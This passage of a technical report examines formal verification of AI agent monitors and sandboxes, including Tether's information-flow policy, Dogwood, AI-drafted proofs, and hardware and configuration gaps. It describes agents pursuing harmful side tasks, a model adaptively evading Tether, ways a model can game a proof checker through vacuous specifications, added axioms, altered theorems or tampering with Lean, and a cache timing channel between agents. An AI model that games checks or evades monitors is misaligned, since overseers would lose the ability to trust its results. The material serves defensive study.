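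This version of the rule is too weak for real use because it ignores what the model has read. Sistla and colleagues' fuller rule tests T ⊔ σ(s) instead of σ(s). The user in the example wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks. Once it has done so, T is Sensitive, and no action in Tether ever lowers T, so the agent can no longer upload even a harmless status report to the outside site. Information flow systems usually offer a way to lower a label deliberately, called declassification. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their test policy did not need it, and say that it would be easy to add.

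### What Tether proves

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, and their prototype runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. It therefore has no second implementation to compare with a model, as Cedar does. Four theorems concern the engine under any policy:

- Adding a permissive rule cannot undo a denial by another rule.
- If a policy requires a second policy, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second.
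- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

Another theorem concerns the 24-rule policy that they used in their experiments. It establishes seven properties for every sequence of allowed actions, however long:

1. Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any.
2. After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent cannot raise its privilege.
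3. The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
4. After seeing such data, it cannot change any protected file except caches, even one that the task would otherwise let it edit.
5. Secret data goes only to local hosts, and Sensitive data only to local hosts and the application's own services.
6. No data reaches a host on the blocklist.
7. If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services.

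The proofs proceed by induction, like those for the page tables earlier. For the first property, the invariant is T ⊑ Sensitive, which is true at the start by assumption. Only reading a resource or receiving network data can change T. The policy allows either action only if σ(r) ⊑ Sensitive, and in that case T ⊔ σ(r) ⊑ Sensitive. Denied actions change nothing, so the invariant holds after every step. A further argument shows that σ stays accurate as data is copied, since the invariant would mean little if a copy could lose its label. A language model drafted the proofs, and Lean's core checked them.

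These theorems are about abstract actions such as copy and upload, but an agent issues shell commands. A separate component called Isolate infers from system calls which abstract actions each command performed. If Isolate misses a copy, the label stays Public and the engine allows an upload it should have refused, even though it applies its rules correctly. The guarantees also assume, without proof, that the host kernel, the system-call tracer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly.

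Isolate is cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats data as having moved between them. Sistla and colleagues used differential testing, as Cedar does, to check the step where Isolate infers abstract actions from real commands, which has no proof. They generated random sequences of file operations and processed each in two ways. They gave the engine the correct abstract actions directly, and they also ran the sequence as real commands and let Isolate infer the actions. Both ways should produce the same decisions and sets of labels.

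Monitors of this type cannot detect some leaks. Noninterference, as defined earlier, compares pairs of runs, but a monitor checks only the current run, so Sistla and colleagues do not claim noninterference.

### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, called trajectories, from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on live services. In a benign trajectory the agent only does its task, while in an adversarial one it also pursues a harmful side task. The evaluation counted only trajectories whose every action Tether can trace and model:

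| Benchmark | Adversarial trajectories | Missed | Benign trajectories | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 0 | 218 | 5 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 0 | 1,372 | 69 (5.0%) |
| Total | 344 | 0 | 1,590 | 74 (4.7%) |

Zero misses do not show that the true miss rate is zero. If Tether missed a fraction p of such trajectories, the chance of no miss in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5 percent satisfies

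(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 344 trajectories it gives

3 / 344 ≈ 0.9 percent

as an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. The separate bounds are about 1.5 percent for MonitoringBenchHonest and 2.1 percent for LinuxArena.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the trials were not independent. MonitoringBenchHonest has four adversarial side tasks and LinuxArena has 81. If all trajectories with the same side task succeeded or failed together, there would be at most 85 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 3.5 percent. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by running drafts of it on benchmark trajectories, so a test on fresh data would be better evidence of how the policy performs on an unfamiliar workload.

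The rule also doesn't cover an attacker who studies the monitor and adapts. To test that case, the team had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the team repaired gaps in Isolate. With no successes in only ten tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent per task.

The evaluation left out a large share of the benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues excluded trajectories that they could not replay in full or whose outside services they could not imitate. Among those they could replay, they judged that no formal monitor could catch 28.2 percent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena, because the harm lies in the meaning of what the agent wrote and not in where data went. A further 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, involved background processes or databases,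 which Tether does not model. The paper gives no counts for these groups and does not make clear whether the percentages refer to all replayable trajectories or only to those outside the evaluation. The 0.9 percent bound does not apply to the excluded trajectories.

Tether can still stop the background and database cases by prohibiting all such operations. But much ordinary software work needs a database, and the false-positive rates above do not include the benign work this prohibition would block.

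Of the 74 wrongly blocked trajectories, 50 involved edits to protected files that were not part of the task, and seven involved undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials justified. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search of a whole disk, which opens secret files and so raises the agent's label. Counting only these 17 would reduce the rate to about 1.1 percent.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. If one trajectory in 1,000 were adversarial, a monitor that caught it and wrongly blocked 4.7 percent of the others would produce about 47 false alarms for each attack.

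The team also ran the same trajectories through Auto Mode, the monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model judges each command. With its default rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the adversarial trajectories and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of the benign ones. When the team gave it Tether's policy as text, the figures were 89.2 and 3.5 percent, so it raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed about one attack in nine. The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out trajectories that can't be judged without understanding content, where a language model should have the advantage.

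### Dogwood and event histories

AWS's Dogwood, released in August 2026, tracks events instead of labels. It extends Cedar with conditions on what happened earlier in a session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and the engine records the relevant events so developers don't have to write code for this. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup returned that account number within the past hour.

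This is a natural way to express rules about order or quantity, such as requiring approval before a payment or limiting the total an agent may transfer in a day. Tether has no such counters, although Sistla and colleagues say they could add them.

Tracing data through a history is harder. For the upload example, Sistla and colleagues wrote a Dogwood rule that forbids uploading a file if an event in the past 24 hours copied the inventory into it and nothing has overwritten it since. This catches the direct copy. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, no single event links the inventory with the report, and catching the chain takes another rule. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, the policy needs

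m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three kinds of action and four copies already make 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120, and a chain of five copies would get past all of them. The alternative is to forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but that also blocks a report copied from a public template. Tether handles all these cases with one rule because each label already summarises the history of its file.

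The developers of a competing system made this comparison, but anyone can check their argument by writing out the rules. No one has tested the two systems side by side. Sistla and colleagues could not run Dogwood on their benchmarks because Strands Box, the AWS sandbox built around it, has its own restricted shell and does not support arbitrary Linux programs.

Dogwood also depends on an accurate event log. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS offers the open-source interpreter for experiments, not production, and that anyone who builds on it has to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and keep customers' histories apart. The effect of a lost event depends on the rule. If the balance lookup were missing from the log, the agent could not make a transfer it should be able to make, but if the copy of the inventory were missing, the forbid rule would have nothing to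 match and the upload would go through.

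## Proofs written by AI models and the cost of verification

Verification takes so much human labour that it has been limited to small components. seL4's original proof took 11 person-years, and SeKVM's took two person-years for a core of 3,800 lines. Most of this labour goes into finding proof steps that the checker will accept, which only specialists can do. Language models can now draft many of those steps, as one did for Tether. A bad draft wastes time, but the checker's small core keeps it from being accepted as proof of a false theorem. People can therefore use a model that is often wrong, provided they state correctly what it has to prove.

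### The model and the checker

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give an example from seL4. A kernel function looks up a list of capabilities, and the theorem says that each capability it returns has an entry in a capability table. In a typical loop between a model and a checker, the proof would develop like this:

1. A person supplies the theorem, the function's definition, and an existing lemma about functions that work through a list.
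2. The model proposes a proof, which replaces the function's name with its definition and then uses the lemma to carry the claim through the list.
3. Isabelle runs the proof step by step. Each step either settles the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. If no goals remain, Isabelle accepts the proof.
4. If a step fails, Isabelle returns an error and the goals that are still open.
5. The model revises the proof, perhaps by proving an extra lemma first, and tries again until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

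The cycle is the same with Dafny or Verus, except that the model writes invariants and hints instead of proof steps.

Repeated failure to prove a theorem can also mean that the theorem is false, as it is for `give_unchecked`, the earlier function without an ownership check. An agent can find the bug by working out why the theorem is false.

### From single theorems to a whole kernel

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on existing seL4 proofs. It writes a whole proof at once, without step 4, because checking each proof step in Isabelle is slow in such a large project. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (52 percent) that were not in its training data. The best earlier result was 27 percent, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems.

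For each theorem, the model received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. It also helped that the seL4 proof was already divided into small lemmas, which kept the successful proofs to about two steps each (670 in total). In the category that links the specification to the C code, the model proved only 13 of 46 theorems. After 128 attempts per theorem, 330 theorems remained unproved, and up to 42,240 more attempts (128 for each) produced only 11 more proofs.

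General-purpose models did not do well on this material either. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) shows them failing to prove a sample seL4 theorem even after several rounds of error messages.

By October, two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), had used AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Code helped them write the proofs and the intermediate specifications. The researchers planned the method, took a large part in designing the layers, and wrote prompts about three times as long as the paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V processor model.

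The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or

1,600,000 / 6,657 ≈ 240 lines of proof per line of code,

which is ten times seL4's ratio. One reason is that the proof concerns the compiled binary on a detailed model of eight cores, with interrupts and power failures. It covers boot code and multicore execution, which seL4's proofs leave out. However, it does not establish noninterference, so it does not rule out one process learning another's secrets. For keeping an agent away from a password, seL4's theorems are still the relevant ones.

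Cryptographic code has been another productive area. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers code translated from Rust into Lean, and *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which works in Verus. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of Gemini agents that verified the core of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proof covers the compiled Arm binary. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that it takes the low-level cryptographic components as assumptions.

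| Task | Model or system | What people supplied | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 theorems | AutoReal-Prover | The theorems and the lemmas each one needs | 341 of 660 proved | Up to 256 attempts each |
| xv6 kernel | Claude Code | The method, the main theorem and much of the design | Whole kernel | 102 days |
| Cryptographic Rust, in Lean | GitHub Copilot, at first with Claude Opus 4.6 | Instructions and proof automation | About 5,100 theorems | A few dollars per line of Rust |
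| Cryptographic Rust, in Verus | CryptoProver | Contracts for the public functions and a library of trusted facts | Internal specifications and full proofs | 11.4 hours, $466.99 in fees |
| Signal's encryption library | AlphaProof Code | Security goals, and a review of every specification | Core protocol code | Four weeks, cost undisclosed |

To put the cost in perspective, suppose a specialist costs $200,000 a year. SeKVM's proof then cost

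2 × 200,000 / 3,800 ≈ $105 per line,

compared with a few dollars for the cryptographic code. The tasks differ, though. A cryptographic function usually runs on its own and has a published mathematical definition, while a hypervisor has several cores changing the same tables. The lower figure also appears to count the models' fees and not the researchers' time.

Even a large fall in cost would not bring Linux within reach if Heiser's square law still applies. With effort = c·n², cutting c by a factor of 100 lets the same budget cover a specification √100 = 10 times as large. The budget for seL4's 8,500 lines would then stretch to 85,000. Reaching 20 million lines would take a cut of

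(20,000,000 / 8,500)² ≈ 5.5 million.

The law comes from proofs that people wrote, and nobody has established whether it holds for models.

### A whole Linux program on x86

Most servers that run agents have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V's. On 30 October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof about a complete x86 Linux program. Leip (2026), reporting on his own team's work in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The team started the project in mid-September and used frontier models with guidance from experts.

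The proof covers the program from launch to exit, including the start-up code of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. That code is a large part of the difficulty because glibc selects versions of common functions optimised for the processor. Its optimised function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. In musl, a simpler library, the same function compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

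The model covers single-threaded programs that contain all their libraries and load at a fixed address. The theorem also assumes a specific processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the process. Under these conditions, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may also crash during start-up, although the theorem limits what it can do before then, such as what it can print. A program that always crashed at start-up could therefore satisfy the theorem, but running the real program once rules that out. The team calls the release a research preview.

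A policy engine that runs as a Linux process might eventually have a proof like this one, but the proof would still depend on the assumption that the Linux kernel works correctly.

### Benchmarks of verified code

Benchmarks give a broader picture than individual projects, but their results quickly become outdated. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received a formal specification and had to write a program and its proof. The models solved 82.2 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean.

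The low Lean score was partly due to the test, which showed a model the state of its proof only five times per task. Models had also trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. The Signal proof a year later suggests that Lean itself did not cause the low score.

*AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system using Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of 782 programs (92.7 percent) in an established Dafny benchmark. On a harder set based on programming competitions, it verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks. When the researchers translated those 52 programs into Python and ran the competition's own tests, only 6 passed, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Python's slowness explains some of these failures, but the specifications also set no limit on time or memory.

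### What the checker lets through

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, write that AI output cannot compromise the soundness of their results because Lean's core checks every proof. This is right as far as the proofs are concerned, but a sound proof can still establish something useless. Here is a specification of sorting in Dafny, with a program that meets it:

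```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{ output := []; }
```

The specification requires each number in the output to be no larger than those after it. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so Dafny accepts the program. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not be enough, because a list of zeros would pass. The missing condition is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

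```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A person who wrote the first version would probably notice the mistake when they saw the program, but a model under pressure to produce an accepted proof may deliver the empty list along with thousands of lines that nobody reads.

Adding an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, has a similar effect. A model can "prove" `give_unchecked` correct by declaring as an axiom that page p is never in another machine's table. The model can also change the theorem. If it adds the precondition that page p is free, `give_unchecked` does preserve the invariant, but the theorem no longer covers the attacker's request. Changing a definition is harder to spot because the theorem's text stays the same.

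The checker can also have a flaw. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions, without giving details, a bug in Lean's core in summer 2026 that briefly let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Even without such a bug, code that runs while Lean compiles a file can add a theorem that the core has never checked.

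### Checking the statement and the checker

*OEIS Open* (2026) tested how many conjectures about number sequences language models could prove. The agents had command-line access and could have cheated by tampering with Lean or with the file containing the statement, so the set-up split each attempt among three containers without network access. Only the text of the proof left the agent's container. A second container compiled it, and a separate program called SafeVerify then passed every submitted theorem through a fresh copy of Lean's core.

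SafeVerify also allows only three axioms. This rules out a shortcut that lets Lean accept the result of running compiled code, which a proof's author can exploit by substituting different code. The researchers still had to trust Lean's core, SafeVerify and the containers.

A reviewer can catch a changed theorem by keeping the approved statement where the agent cannot alter it and comparing it with the submitted one. Mereja reports such a comparison for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A second checker protects against flaws in the first. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, versions of Lean's core exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A second checker does not help with a weak specification, because both checkers would accept the empty list.

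People therefore have to read the specifications. Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a reply, and warned that its paper, Lean statements and running code may not agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) says that someone has to check the Lean statements by hand, with the help of an included interactive viewer. There can be a lot to read. According to Libnanews, the Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rests on some 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that have to be trusted. Those 26,000 lines are equal to only 0.4 percent of the proof's length, but they are almost seven times as long as SeKVM's entire core. The description of the processor can at least be reused for other programs.

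Readers can also test a specification by giving it programs that ought to fail. The empty-list program is such a test for sorting. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and that AlphaProof Code proved both faulty versions insecure. This shows that the specification excludes those two bugs, though not that it excludes others. Some checks need no knowledge of the program. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) lists searches for missing postconditions, postconditions that are always true and commands that skip a proof, with a language model reviewing the code for other tricks.

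### Whether verification will become routine

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the verification company &Truth, expects software verification to spread. "It is possible to do something that was not possible before," he told the *New York Times* reporter Metz in *Cyber Defence*, pointing to recent AI proofs in mathematics. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4, argues in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry and that the remaining obstacles, such as tools that are painful to use, are largely self-inflicted. Both men have a commercial interest in wider use of verification.

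DeepMind's researchers finished their proof in only four weeks, but most of their effort went into specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Metz makes the related point that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong when software is in use. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official for technology security, adds in the summit abstracts that a system can be unpredictable even if each component behaves exactly as proven.

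An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a good specification matters. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs by trying to argue, in ordinary language, that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that it found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code should obey, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule. Models are improving at inferring the rules. In a code-review version of the test that didn't provide them, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, since on the nine bugs that no model recalled from training, Opus 4.5 found 1 and Mythos 5.2 found 5.

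The verification company Theorem argues that software can generate many specifications from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for checking translations between proof languages, which uses the original program to derive a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, in a joint project between Theorem and Anthropic, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions.

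In each of these successes, the specification was already available or could be reused. A translation has an original to match, "does not crash" means much the same for every library, and cryptographic code usually has a published standard. Isolation between virtual machines is general enough that one careful specification can serve many users. An agent's policy has no such model to copy, because rules such as keeping inventory data inside the company come from the company itself.

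Maintenance is divided between agents and people in the same way. Quentin Ochem of AdaCore, which sells verification tools, had a seven-year-old proof that failed in the latest version of its prover, although the code was unchanged and still correct. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), he estimates the repair at several days of focused work and describes giving it to an agent, which could rely on the specifications already in the code. If the company later allows its agent to upload summaries of the inventory, an agent can redo the proofs, but someone at the company has to decide what counts as a summary.

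## What a proof does not cover

A machine-checked proof is a conditional result. If A₁ to Aₙ are its assumptions, it establishes

A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ ⇒ the property holds.

If an assumption is false for a particular machine, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that machine. Assumptions about the specification, the code around the verified part, the compiler, the hardware, timing and the system's configuration have all failed in practice.

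Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) counted such failures in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research projects with correctness proofs for software that keeps data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

| Location | Bugs |
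|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The search results suggest looking first at the places where verified code meets its assumptions, though they could not show that the verified protocols were free of bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

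### Incomplete specifications

A security proof for the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 did not cover what happens when a device installs the same key twice. In 2005, He and colleagues proved that WPA2's handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on an encryption key, keeps the key secret. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

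The attacker never learned the key, so the proved property still held, but the proof's model did not include key installation. Manufacturers changed their software to prevent reinstallation, and Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) later proved the patched protocol secure in a more detailed model. The sorting specification that an empty list satisfied had the same kind of gap, but that gap is easier to find.

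### The code around the verified part

Verified code usually depends on unverified code to read its input or access the hardware. In November 2025, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a Rust library with verified cryptographic code, computed wrong keys and signatures on some Arm processors. The fault was in a small unverified function that runs only when the processor lacks a particular instruction, so tests on a processor with that instruction would not run the function.

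Sometimes the proof covers none of the program that people install. Hazmat is an open-source tool that runs coding agents in a separate account on the user's computer and shares only the project directory with them. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* reports that about 5.5 percent of the tool's code is a TLA+ specification, and that the project calls its design verified on that basis. The checker examined the containment model, but the tool is a separate program written in Go, with its own bugs.

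On macOS, Hazmat backs up the project, builds a sandbox policy for the session, switches to the agent's account and starts the agent. A TLA+ model can show that no sequence of steps starts the agent before the policy exists. But if the Go code wrote the wrong path into the policy, the model would still pass, because the checker doesn't read that code.

Hazmat also comes with a demonstration in which a contained command writes a file to a project but fails to read a private key outside it. This tests only one path, but it tests the installed program. One could link the program to the model more strongly by recording what the program does in many sessions and checking that the model allows each recorded sequence. AWS compares Cedar's Rust program with its Lean model for the same purpose.

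### From the kernel's proof to a program's proof

There is also a gap between seL4's proofs and any proof about a program that runs on it. In the earlier seL4 design, the policy component waits for the agent's next request by making a system call, Recv. A proof about the component needs a contract for that call, for example:

{the component may receive on channel c} Recv(c) {the component has a signal that another process sent on c, and nothing else it can see has changed}

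The seL4 reference manual describes such behaviour in English. The kernel's proofs show that its C code follows the abstract specification, but Sison points out that nobody has proved that the abstract specification meets these contracts. Researchers have verified the main message loop of the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, but their proof assumes that the contracts hold.

Recv is difficult because it may block. If no signal is waiting, the kernel suspends the caller until another process sends one. For the program this is a single call, but for the kernel it is a series of separate events:

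e₀, e₁, …, eₖ, eₖ₊₁.

Here e₀ is the call that blocks, eₖ₊₁ is the signal that wakes the caller, and the k events between them are unrelated system calls and interrupts, where k can be any number. One way to join them is with an invariant J, which states that the caller is waiting on c and that its own state has not changed. The proof must show that e₀ establishes J, that every unrelated event preserves J, and that if J holds when the final signal occurs, the postcondition holds afterward. The contract then holds for every k by induction.

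Sison found no earlier kernel verification that proved such a contract for a call that waits for another process. His group's first proofs cover a few cases, and the group next plans to cover the calls that the Microkit uses. Until then, only a manual in English would connect the theorem about a verified policy component to the theorem about the seL4 kernel beneath it.

### Compilers and runtimes

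In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how often compilers are wrong. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random valid C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

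One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved in Coq that the code it generates behaves like the source program. Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but outside the proof. Some were in the part that first reads the C code, which was then unproved. Others came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the maximum size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could emit a number that didn't fit and rely on the next tool to reject it. Csmith found no bugs in the optimising stages, where the other compilers had many. Further testing of the development version used about six years of processor time and didn't find a case where CompCert generated wrong code.

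A verified compiler removes most of this risk, and so does checking each compiled binary, as the seL4 project does. Neither helps with a runtime, the supporting code that a language such as Lean or Go adds to every program, so Tether still depends on Lean's runtime.

### Hardware faults

Every proof so far assumes that memory keeps what the processor writes to it. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules and found that heavy use of one row flipped bits in adjacent rows in 110 of them, which is known as the Rowhammer effect.

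A single flip can undo a proof about page tables. In the earlier example, the hypervisor's table maps an agent's guest page 12 to physical page 9,071. In binary, 9,071 includes the bit worth 8,192. If that bit flips from 1 to 0, the entry points to page

9,071 − 8,192 = 879,

which may belong to another customer. The invariant that ties tables to owners is now false, although every instruction of the hypervisor ran correctly.

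Memory manufacturers have since added defences, with mixed success. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2025) caused bit flips on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. In one test they took over an ordinary computer in 109 seconds. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the flips on their test machines but slowed them by 8.4 percent. Memory with error correction can also repair single flips, but it may fail to correct several flips close together. Both defences are in hardware, so anyone writing a proof about software has to assume that they work.

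### Timing channels and time protection

Suppose two agents share a processor. The first can read the company's inventory but has no network connection. The second has a connection but can't read the inventory. Their memory does not overlap and no capability lets them communicate. However, they share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A read from the cache might take 5 nanoseconds and a read from main memory 80. Sison shows how this difference becomes a channel:

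1. The second agent reads its own memory until its data fills one part of the cache.
2. The first agent runs. To send a 1, it reads data of its own that belongs in the same part of the cache, which pushes out the second agent's data. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The second agent reads its memory again and measures the time. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

If this cycle repeats 500 times a second, a 256-bit key takes about half a second to send. Using many parts of the cache at once would be faster. Even a program that was not designed to leak anything leaves traces of a secret key in the cache if the key affects which addresses it reads.

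None of these steps violates seL4's confidentiality theorem, because the observer in that theorem can see memory and registers but not the time. If the observer could also see a clock, two states that differed only in the inventory could look different to the second agent, and the proof would fail.

Time protection is a set of kernel features that closes such channels. Qian Ge and colleagues, who developed it for seL4, require that the kernel either divide each piece of hidden processor state between programs or reset it when one program gives way to another. For large caches outside the processor core, the kernel can use cache colouring. The physical address of a page determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, so pages fall into groups, or colours, that never compete for space. Their number is

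colours = cache size / (ways × page size),

where "ways" is the number of alternative slots for each address. A 2-megabyte cache with 16 ways and 4-kilobyte pages has

2,097,152 / (16 × 4,096) = 32 colours.

If the kernel gives the first agent four colours and the second agent four others, neither can push out the other's data. But each also gets only an eighth of the computer's memory, because a page's colour depends on where it is in memory. Sison mentions this poor use of memory as a drawback.

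Colouring does not work for the small caches and buffers inside a core, so the kernel must flush them at every switch. The time this takes can depend on what the first agent left there, which would be another channel. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed moment before it lets the second agent run:

start of second agent = end of first agent's turn + W,

where W is the longest time a switch can take. If switches take between 8 and 20 microseconds, every switch lasts 20.

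Ge's measurements on seL4 showed that this works as far as the hardware allows. None of the x86 and Arm processors she tested could flush all the hidden state in a core, and some had no way to switch off the parts they could not flush. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zurich on an open-source RISC-V processor that has the missing features. One instruction flushes the state inside a core and waits until a set time, and the kernel can separately flush adjustable partitions of the large cache.

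When one agent may send data to another through a shared page but nothing may flow back, the kernel has to flush that page's part of the cache separately. If the receiver reads or even erases the page, it changes what is in the cache, and without the flush the sender can detect this by timing its own access.

In July 2026, the proof that seL4 enforces time protection was still unfinished. The researchers had formalised the requirements in Isabelle and were working them into the kernel's existing proofs. They found the proof feasible on suitable hardware. Software can fill a cache with known data instead of flushing it, but proving that this works would require an exact model of how each cache chooses what to discard, which manufacturers are unlikely to publish. The finished proof will apply only to processors with the required features.

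### Configuration

A correct sandbox offers no protection if someone connects it to the wrong network. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 security evaluation runs, which found three incidents of Claude reaching real organisations' computers. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment. Willison also quotes the technology chief of Modal, a sandbox provider, who said that a customer had published an address through which anyone could run code in the customer's sandboxes, and that Modal's isolation was not compromised.

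Proof and review help only if operators install the corrected software. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that OpenAI rebuilt a server in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

One remedy is to generate the configuration from a short description and prove that the two match, as seL4's developers have done for one configuration. It takes less work to test the boundary from the inside before the agent starts, for instance by trying to reach an outside address that should be blocked. Before each session, Hazmat also displays what the agent will be able to read, write and contact, which helps if someone reads the list.

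### Whether the running program is the checked one

A proof or good review of source code does not guarantee that the program a customer runs matches that code. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code as the company compiled its product. SolarWinds then sent the result to thousands of customers with a valid signature, which only identified who had released the program.

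A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always give exactly the same file. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of the build or the order in which a computer lists files. Anyone can then check that a program matches its source code by rebuilding it and comparing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If several independent people get the same hash, an attacker would have had to compromise all their computers or a tool they all use to tamper with the file. A flawed compiler, for example, would give everyone the same flawed file.

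A public log makes it harder for a publisher to give one customer a special version. The publisher adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read, and the log's operator signs a summary of the whole list. The log stores its entries as a tree in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it, so proving that a release is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. If the operator removes an entry or shows different lists to different people, the summaries stop matching, and anyone who compares them can prove it.

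Builds and logs identify the right file, but not what a distant server has loaded. Attestation supplies that evidence, often together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the host operating system and the hypervisor. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, put the agent in one such machine and its supervisor, which checks policies and holds credentials, in another. The agent's only routes to files and the network lead through the supervisor. Suppose the company in the upload example wants to give its access token to the supervisor and to nothing else:

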